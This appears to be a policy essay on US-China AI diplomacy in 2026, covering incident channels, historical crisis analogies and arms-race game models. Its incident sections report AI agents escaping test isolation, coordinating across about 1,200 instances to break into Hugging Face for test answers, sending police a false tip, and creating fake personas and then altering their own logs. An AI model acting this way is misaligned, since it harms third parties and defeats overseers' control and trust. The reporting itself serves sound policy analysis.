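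The May summit produced little in writing about AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI without saying when it would begin, and that Washington issued no similar statement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft and billions of dollars of farm exports but does not mention AI. Bessent did talk on American television about a new dialogue. When asked afterwards about cyberattacks, Trump said he had raised them with President Xi Jinping and that Xi had replied by bringing up American attacks on China. Trump added that "what they do, we do too".

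The two governments made progress in September, when Xi made a state visit to Washington. Bessent focused on the alert system at the preparatory talks, as Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both governments announced the result on the weekend of 26 September, along with plans to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

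Bessent gave more detail in remarks released on 11 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its models, and the two would share good practices for testing models before release. He did not say when this would start or how the alerts would work.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

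### Two versions of one agreement

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet from September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text. They make it possible to compare what each government told its own public:

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
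|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No mention of AI in the fact sheet | A dialogue on AI, with no date |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", to meet next "by November 2026"; a channel for "SI incidents" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to AI", to meet next "in November 2026"; a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | Some "joint guardrails", in Trump's words; human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |

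The September texts match almost word for word, so officials had evidently negotiated the wording. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI", as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

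The American term "super intelligence" is easy to misread. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, and many of those who fear losing control of AI have such a system in mind. Trump uses the term for AI in general, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". A reader who came across a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" might wrongly conclude that Washington had accepted the scientists' gravest warnings.

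Each government also stressed its own concerns. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, keep it under human control, and draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. The last point is hard to separate from China's long-standing complaint about American chip controls. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Xi's remarks made the talks sound like the start of wider cooperation, while Kratsios was assuring Americans that they would lead to very little.

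### How much did the model cause?

The timing is the best evidence that Mythos Preview mattered. Within a month of publishing a plan to leave AI companies largely alone, the White House was meeting banks and Anthropic about the model's dangers, and by early May it was considering government reviews. Officials' actions also fit what the model had shown. They talked to banks about hacking, arranged to test models before release, and asked China about threats from criminals. Platformer, whose writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee, attributes the change in Washington to Mythos. Sullivan, who has no reason to flatter the Trump administration, also said that its attitude to talks with China had changed within weeks.

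However, work on part of the new policy began before Mythos Preview came out, according to one of the two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. The White House's cyber office was drafting a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models that government bodies use. This shows that some officials were already worried, but the plan covered only models for government use, so it does not account for the proposal to review every new frontier model.

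Polls also found that only a minority of Americans viewed AI positively, and many blamed data centres for higher electricity bills or feared for their jobs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told GZERO Media that opposing all regulation would soon be politically untenable. Public pressure probably made it easier for a Republican White House to change its position, but it doesn't explain the choice of policy well, because testing a model's hacking ability does nothing for people worried about their jobs or electricity bills.

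The summer's incidents, including a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, came after the spring's decisions in Washington. They may have helped officials decide in September what an alert system was for. But just before the May summit, an American official had already talked about opening a communication channel on AI, so the incidents cannot have been the original reason for it.

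The agreement with China may instead have come from trade bargaining. The dialogue was one of eight items on the Chinese list, which also included tariff reductions on $30 billion of goods and the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. Leaders at a summit like to have something to announce, and a dialogue is easy to agree to. But the American trade representative said that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls in May, which makes the simplest kind of deal, safety talks in return for chips, less likely.

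Bessent's position may explain how an alarm about American finance reached the US–China talks. He heard the warnings from the banks and was also handling much of the negotiation with China. If Anthropic had first alarmed an official with no part in those talks, the warning might have taken much longer to reach Beijing.

If Anthropic had kept quiet, American officials would probably have faced a similar problem later in 2026, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks and Epoch AI put that model two to three months ahead of the trend. Anthropic's announcement gave officials an earlier start and a vivid, named example. It probably influenced when Washington acted, and its choice of cyber risk as the first concern, more than whether it would eventually act.

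### The four tests

American officials clearly came to believe that models like Mythos Preview were dangerous. There is much less evidence that Chinese officials did. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) says that high-level concern rose in both countries, and American officials spoke of alarm in both capitals, but neither account quotes a Chinese official who was alarmed by the model. Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by it "to the point of despair", which sounds more like dismay at falling behind than fear of cyberattacks.

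The two governments agree on one cause of danger, people outside government who misuse AI. Xi's "misuse and abuse" and the Treasury's "non-state actors" are close enough in meaning for officials to work with. The United States and China also have a practical reason to cooperate, because keeping the most capable hacking models away from criminals would achieve little in either country if the other published similar ones for anyone to download.

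The United States and China are much further apart on hacking by governments. American agencies accuse China of gaining lasting access to US energy, water and communications networks, and Trump effectively admitted after the May summit that the United States does similar things. Neither government has offered to stop using AI for this. If an AI agent broke into a foreign power station's computers, it might be an accident, a crime or a military operation. An alert channel could help the two sides work out which it was, but only if each believed the other's explanation.

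The September agreement did more to create mutual knowledge of AI's risks than anything the scientists' dialogues or the UN panel had produced. Both governments publicly acknowledged, in nearly identical words, that these risks are serious enough to need a channel for incidents. Each can see that the other has said so to its own people, but can't be sure why. In reports collected by Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead. They expected China to respond to any further controls by becoming more self-reliant.

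Some American supporters of the talks give Beijing reason for suspicion. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, told an audience in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, and that it helps Americans understand Chinese vulnerabilities. Chinese experts interviewed for *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* said they feared that joint tests of models could become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese firms. They also doubted that an American promise would survive the next change of government, and the three reversals over Anthropic's models in June are unlikely to have reassured them.

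The United States went from rejecting safety tests to arranging voluntary ones with most of its leading developers. A change is harder to identify in China, where the government was already reviewing models. So far, the two countries have held a series of meetings and planned a channel. Neither government has agreed to limit what its companies build.

### Cyber risk or loss of control?

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws "when directed by a user to do so". This was evidence only of ability, so a government could take it seriously and still regard loss of control as science fiction. Most of Washington's response in the spring, from the bank meeting to the agenda for Beijing, concerned people using AI to attack computers.

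American and Chinese experts in the unofficial talks still had different concerns after Mythos Preview, according to the participant's account. American participants wanted to discuss models that deceive people or act beyond their instructions, and some proposed building a shutdown switch into the most advanced systems. Chinese participants were more concerned with chip restrictions, copyright and the content that models produce. Some asked why the United States did not start by restraining its own companies if it was so afraid of frontier AI. Sullivan thought Chinese officials found the American fears "a bit abstract", partly because Chinese firms were concentrating on practical uses of AI instead of trying to match human intelligence in general. Remler doubted this. He thought China had fallen behind because it lacked computing power and was presenting its focus on practical uses as a choice.

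China's leaders now talk about human control more readily than the White House does. Xi warned of loss of control in his July speech in Shanghai and called for human control in September. But "human control" can mean that a soldier approves each strike, that a state supervises its companies, or that scientists can switch off a system that resists them. The military meaning is the only one on which an American official has reported agreement between the two leaders, and Bessent's account is the only source for that agreement.

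The alert channel could still cover loss of control. Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving each country's models, which would include a model that acted on its own as well as one that a criminal misused. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that the talks might deal with models behaving unexpectedly. But neither government has published a definition of an incident. If a Chinese company found that one of its models had copied itself to a server abroad, officials in Beijing could not tell from the September text whether they had promised to call Washington.

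## Do accidents and disasters teach governments better?

When American and Chinese officials announced their channel for AI incidents in September 2026, they already had several real incidents to consider. In July, AI agents at OpenAI had broken into another company's computers, and more cases came out during the autumn. Three earlier emergencies only partly support the idea that accidents settle arguments which reports and demonstrations leave open. Governments changed some rules within months of the Cuban missile crisis and the Chernobyl accident, but took more than five years to agree on a pandemic treaty after Covid-19 appeared. After each emergency, people disagreed about what had gone wrong.

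### Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries were close to war. Their leaders had trouble exchanging messages. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that a telegraph company's messenger came by bicycle to collect his coded cables. Khrushchev had Moscow radio broadcast his final offer to withdraw the missiles because the usual channels were too slow.

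After the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments both quickly saw that they needed better communication. In June 1963 they agreed on a hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, which was working by the end of August. That month they also signed the partial test ban with Britain. American officials had proposed a direct link before the crisis, and the test ban talks were already years old, but the crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to conclude both agreements.

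The two sides drew opposite conclusions about military strength from the Cuban missile crisis. Many Soviet leaders thought they had backed down because they had too few missiles, and the diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and about 1,500 by 1972, more than the United States. The crisis cannot explain the whole build-up, since Moscow had approved one of the main missiles, the R-36, six months before it began.

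Many Americans concluded that Kennedy had won by standing firm, because they didn't know he had secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, admitted in 1988 that the secrecy had misled people. China's leaders thought Khrushchev had been reckless and then cowardly. They refused to sign the test ban and exploded their own atomic bomb in October 1964.

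American officials could not learn from some of the most alarming facts of the Cuban missile crisis because they did not know them. At a conference in Havana in 1992, a Soviet general told veterans of the crisis that his country's troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons. At another Havana conference in 2002, they heard how close a Soviet submarine captain may have come to firing a nuclear torpedo at the American ships harassing him.

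### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident nearly three days later, after radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station about 1,100 kilometres away and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation.

New international rules followed unusually quickly. On 26 September, governments adopted a convention that obliges its members to notify other countries of an accident whose fallout might reach them, and a second convention on emergency help. The first came into force a month later. Every government could imagine being downwind of an accident, and promising to warn the neighbours was a small commitment. The drafters could also start from voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had issued the year before. The notification convention has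 obvious gaps. The government responsible for an accident judges whether it matters to other countries, and it need not report accidents with nuclear weapons.

Experts took much longer to agree on the cause. In August 1986, Soviet scientists presented a long and surprisingly frank report in Vienna, which put most of the blame on the plant's operators. The IAEA's safety advisers broadly accepted this account, but in 1992 they gave more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly speed up the reaction when operators inserted them to stop it. Soviet specialists had noticed this effect in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was.

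Countries also drew different lessons from the accident. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy shut its last reactors in 1990, while France kept building. Western engineers pointed out that their own regulators would never have licensed such a reactor, which was true but also gave them a reason to learn less from the accident. Gorbachev wrote twenty years later that Chernobyl had let him imagine the effects of a nuclear bomb much more clearly.

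### Covid-19

Covid-19 suggests that the size of a disaster is not enough to create shared understanding. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

Scientists learned about the Covid-19 virus quickly. Chinese researchers published its genetic sequence in January 2020, and doctors were giving the first vaccines before the end of the year. Recent experience helped some governments too. MERS, a related disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. The government then changed its rules so it could approve tests quickly in an emergency, and in early 2020 South Korea was testing for Covid-19 on a large scale while many richer countries were struggling to begin.

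Governments never agreed on where the Covid-19 virus came from. It may have passed from animals to people, probably at a market in Wuhan, or escaped from a laboratory there. In June 2025 a WHO expert group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary data. By then the White House had put up a web page blaming a Wuhan laboratory, and the Chinese government had published a white paper suggesting the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States.

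The WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted one in May 2025, by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions. China voted in favour, and the United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part. The most contested question was what countries should get in return for sharing samples of dangerous germs. The negotiators put it off to an annex, and no country could ratify the agreement until that was settled.

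### Why people draw different lessons

When investigators cannot establish a cause, each government can choose the explanation that suits it. Covid-19 differs most clearly from Chernobyl in this respect, since the source of the Chernobyl disaster was never in doubt. Governments that disagree about the cause will also favour different remedies, such as regulating the wildlife trade if they blame animal markets or inspecting laboratories if they blame a laboratory.

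Fear of blame makes the cause of an accident harder to establish, because the people who have the evidence may also be responsible. Soviet officials had more than a dozen other reactors of the Chernobyl type in service, so blaming a few operators was much more convenient than blaming the design. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that commanders of American nuclear forces also blamed individuals after near-accidents and withheld details to protect their organisations' reputations, and so learned less than they could have.

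Existing beliefs shape what people learn from an accident, even when they agree on the facts. In experiments published in 1991, the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of a technology the same accounts of breakdowns that had not become catastrophes. Supporters tended to take comfort that the safeguards had worked, while opponents worried that the breakdown had happened at all. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. An AI accident that did little damage could easily have the same effect.

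### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem and can lead to new policy. Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997). By his definition, the event is also fairly rare, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. People who already wanted a change then use the attention to press for it, while their opponents try to play the event down or explain it differently.

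Birkland tested the theory using congressional testimony given after hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and it passed a law within 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Hurricanes did far more damage but had less effect on policy, because few organised groups were pressing for better preparation and the hearings mostly concerned relief. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were both well organised, and each side used the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to support its case.

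According to this theory, what policymakers do after a disaster depends heavily on which proposals are ready beforehand. The hotline, the test ban and the notification convention fit the theory, since diplomats or experts had begun work on each before the emergency.

Voters give politicians little reason to prepare for disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), compared federal disaster spending with the vote in American counties at presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They found that the president's party won more votes where the government had paid for relief, but they detected no gain from spending on preparedness, even though they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of later damage. The federal government was spending roughly $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparedness.

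The $15 figure is an average for small programmes, and the return would probably fall if governments spent much more. Voters may also not have noticed the preparedness money, since a sandbag in a warehouse is less visible than a cheque after a flood. Either way, politicians have the same incentive. A president who prevents an AI disaster cannot show voters what was prevented, and the companies that had to pay for the precautions can call them unnecessary.

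### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not plan to release. It had turned off safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, and had tried to cut the two models off from the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got onto the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them, although nobody had told them to attack the company.

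The scale was also new. *AI智能体“组团作弊”* (Lü, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that investigated the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI's technical report reveals a series of missed warnings:

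| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another on a shared server |
| 26 May | Agents used the server to reach the internet; around this time an internal team noticed some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm; staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity put the server out of service; OpenAI took it offline and began repairs |
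| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents found another way onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity |

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* faults OpenAI for patching the immediate flaws and carrying on without addressing its models' tendency to cheat. OpenAI had the logs, the models and some of the world's best-qualified staff, yet it did not learn enough from several small accidents to prevent a larger one. Governments usually have less to learn from, because they hear of an accident later and from the company responsible.

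Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself and told the public on 16 July. Like the Swedes in 1986, it had detected someone else's accident. The fallout in 1986 could be traced to a Soviet reactor, but Hugging Face could tell only that an AI agent was responsible. It did not know which model was behind the intrusion until OpenAI came forward, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If the agents had belonged to a company in a rival country that kept quiet, American officials might have spent weeks wondering whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack.

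### Accidents that came out late

Other cases took longer to reach the public. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

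Anthropic had similar problems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police marked it as spam, so it did no harm, but they complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Lü adds a case from tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran with internet access. An agent created several fake people online, used them to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and then altered its activity records to look harmless.

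These delays reduce an accident's effect on policy. In Birkland's theory, an event gets much of its force from everyone learning of it at once, and that doesn't happen when a summary comes out three months later. A company may need time to find out what happened, and a premature account can be wrong. But the company can also wait for a quiet week to publish, or release several cases together so that no single one gets much attention.

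### One breach, several morals

Even within the United States, people disagreed about what the Hugging Face breach meant. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the main lesson was that security and safety must keep up with what models can do, and it encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. In a quote in the same announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that no company working in secret would solve AI safety and that every defender needed broad access to AI.

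According to *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026), Delangue objected that leading American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, an open model from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI. People could therefore take the breach as proof either that powerful models need tighter control or that tight control leaves victims helpless. Both arguments have some force, since the attack came from some models and the refusals from others.

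*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its culture put growth ahead of safety and that it misled the public. Bonta's office says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all of them. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, and that every major AI laboratory had had the same problem.

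A court can compel a company to hand over documents, and the public may eventually learn more from them than from any voluntary report. Until then, a lawsuit gives the company's lawyers a reason to say as little as possible. Sagan's commanders had the same incentive, and aviation authorities try to avoid creating it by keeping safety investigations separate from those that assign blame.

### What lawmakers did

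On 23 July, within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies had heard of the intrusion. The sponsors already had a proposal and used the accident to argue for it, as Birkland would expect.

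However, the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the breach. Developers would have to report a short list of serious events, and only those that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they began their attack, even though it affected another company's servers.

Lawmakers have since proposed broader plans. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) covers three. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. None of the three had become law by early December.

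The European Union already has a law, the AI Act, but may have trouble applying it. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report on 4 December, said the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. Legislators in both places seem to have assumed that a model is dangerous mainly once customers can use it.

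Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident itself "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher measures. The government knew who was to blame and had no domestic AI company to protect.

The companies changed their conduct first. OpenAI paused some of its training of frontier models on 19 August, and its largest planned training run was still on hold a week later. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. These steps were voluntary, and the companies can reverse them.

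### Did Beijing draw a lesson?

Chinese readers heard about the breach quickly. On 28 July the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily published *科普一下* (Chen, 2026), a short video in which an expert was to explain whether AI might one day "rebel". Yicai covered the investigators' findings within a day of their release.

The closest thing to an official lesson is the new edition of the government's AI safety framework, issued on 14 September at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that broke out of isolation to raise their test scores and intruded into real outside systems. The committee names no company, but the description matches the Hugging Face breach. Much as OpenAI did, the committee attributes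 this behaviour to models breaking rules to complete a task. It also calls for stronger precautions against agents that go out of control, and it published the whole text in both Chinese and English.

The breach probably changed a passage in this document more than it changed Chinese policy, because it seems to have confirmed a worry that Chinese regulators had already written down. The regulator had issued earlier editions in September 2024 and September 2025, so another was due. Both already covered loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and in May 2026 Chinese authorities had told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents.

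The framework also contains older complaints about the United States. The committee criticizes closed models, which include most of the leading American ones, because outsiders cannot easily check them. It also lists as a safety risk the "unilateral" export controls that certain countries use to cut others off from chips and software. An American official looking for common ground in the text would find American trade policy listed with the Hugging Face breach under AI's inherent risks.

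Other Chinese officials worried mainly about what the United States could do with AI. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. This showed alarm about Mythos more clearly than anything Chinese officials had said in public in the spring, but Chen's concern was how a rival could use the model. The next day the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei's appeal for a slowdown by saying that spreading "threat narratives" and confrontation could only hinder the governance of AI, as quoted in Xinhua's *Распространение нарративов об угрозах со стороны искусственного интеллекта* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei had also urged Washington to restrain China's AI capabilities,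 which explains part of the hostility. Chinese officials could easily dismiss his warning because it came with that demand.

*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks". Xu may be right that people understand a danger better once they have experienced it, but a company that follows his advice must first build the dangerous system. China also had its own example by then, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past the limits of a test environment in August, though foreign testers reported it.

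### Accidents and demonstrations compared

The White House reacted faster to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview than to the breach. The president signed his order on voluntary testing 56 days after the announcement, although the model had harmed nobody. Congress had a bill but no law 56 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, which did have a victim. The comparison is a little unfair, because the government had already taken the easy steps by July. But the announcement also had advantages that an accident lacks. Anthropic wanted officials to know what the model could do, said who was at risk, and offered them a way to help, whereas OpenAI had to explain a failure.

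The OpenAI accident is stronger evidence than the Mythos announcement in one important way, because the models attacked a real company without instructions to do so, and staff who had seen warnings let them continue. The announcement concerned what a model could do when a person directed it. The accident is also evidence against the sceptic's claim that nobody would give a dangerous system the opportunity to do harm. Sceptics can still reasonably answer that ordinary security would have prevented the breach, since OpenAI turned off its safeguards, shared a password among its agents and ignored alarms. OpenAI partly agrees, since its report concludes that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have caught the attack.

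The four tests give mixed results for all these events:

| Event | Did both sides think the danger real? | Did they agree on its cause? | Did each know what the other thought? | Did they act differently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis | Yes | On slow communication, but not on who was at fault | Partly; some facts stayed secret for decades | Hotline and test ban, then more Soviet missiles |
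| Chernobyl | Yes | Broadly, but only after six years | Yes | Notification rules within five months |
| Covid-19 | Yes | No | Yes, including whom the other blamed | A limited agreement after five years, without the United States |
| AI incidents of 2026 | Some officials in both countries did | On the models' behaviour, but not on who or what lay behind it | To some extent, from public documents | The companies did more than the governments |

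American and Chinese technical experts now describe the misbehaviour of AI agents in much the same terms and can read each other's work, which is more than they shared about Covid-19. Their governments still explain the misbehaviour differently. In its lawsuit, California blames careless companies, while in its framework China puts part of the blame on American secrecy and dominance.

The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September resembles the 1986 convention adopted after Chernobyl, but it is much vaguer. The convention lists what a government must report, including the time and place of the accident, its likely cause and the weather. Washington and Beijing have published no such list. They would also have to use the channel when relations were bad. Thorbecke recalls that when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach the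 Chinese military on a crisis line, but Beijing declined the call.

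## Can showing the danger make rivals race harder?

China's minister of state security worried about what the United States could do with Claude Mythos. Other Chinese officials privately feared that it could become an offensive cyber weapon, as Stan reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). They had some grounds for this fear. In June the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentioned reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency (NSA) to work on offensive cyber operations.

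Demonstrating a dangerous ability also shows that it is worth having. The Franck Report raised the same worry about the atomic bomb in 1945. A government that watches a model break into a network may decide that nobody should build such models, or that it must have a better one before its rival does.

### A race between two states

A simple game shows how a demonstration could push governments either way. The numbers are invented for illustration. Two states each choose whether to race towards more powerful AI or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains an advantage worth *V* and the other loses *V*. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Racing can also cause a disaster that costs each state *D*, no matter who caused it. The probability of disaster is *q* if one state races and *p* if both do. On average, a state can expect:

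| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −*V* − *qD* |
| Race | *V* − *qD* | −*pD* |

Let *D* be 100, *V* 10, *q* 0.05 and *p* 0.12. A state that races alone gets 10 − 5 = 5, which is better than the 0 it gets if both hold back. If its rival is racing, it gets −12 by racing too and −15 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and end up with −12, though they could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

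Now suppose a demonstration convinces both states that AI is more dangerous than they had thought, so that *q* is 0.15 and *p* is 0.22. Racing alone now gives −5, so a state that expects its rival to hold back will also hold back. But a state that expects its rival to race still does slightly better by racing, with −22 instead of −25. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 37.5 percent. Common knowledge of the danger would help, because each state would know that the other had the same reason to hold back. If the demonstration convinces only one state, that state will expect the other to race and will race too.

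The demonstration may also make the prize look bigger. If *V* rises to 20, the payoff from racing alone returns to 5, and racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does.

| What both states believe | Race alone | Hold back while the other races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest danger (*V* = 10, *q* = 0.05, *p* = 0.12) | 5 | −15 | −12 | Both race |
| Greater danger (*V* = 10, *q* = 0.15, *p* = 0.22) | −5 | −25 | −22 | Both hold back, or both race |
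| Greater danger and a bigger prize (*V* = 20, *q* = 0.15, *p* = 0.22) | 5 | −35 | −22 | Both race |

More generally, racing alone is worthwhile if *V* is greater than *qD*, and joining a rival's race is worthwhile if *V* is greater than (*p* − *q*)*D*. A state that expects its rival to race therefore weighs only the danger that its own racing adds. In all three cases it adds 7 points, which is less than the advantage at stake. If it added nothing, even an enormous disaster would not deter the state. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this result in a more elaborate model, where the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision and both race however large the catastrophe is. A demonstration may thus encourage more restraint if it shows that competition makes AI more dangerous, for example by pushing companies to skip tests, than if it shows that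 AI is dangerous whoever builds it.

### What published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

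Capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners. With μ at 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

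Disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more knowledge of capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a close competitor forces it to take risks.

This result is easy to misapply to demonstrations, because all the teams in the model already understand the danger. They do worse when they know how strong they and their rivals are. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos gave governments information about both the danger and competitors' strength. Testers could try to separate the two, for example by describing what the best models can do without ranking companies or countries. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

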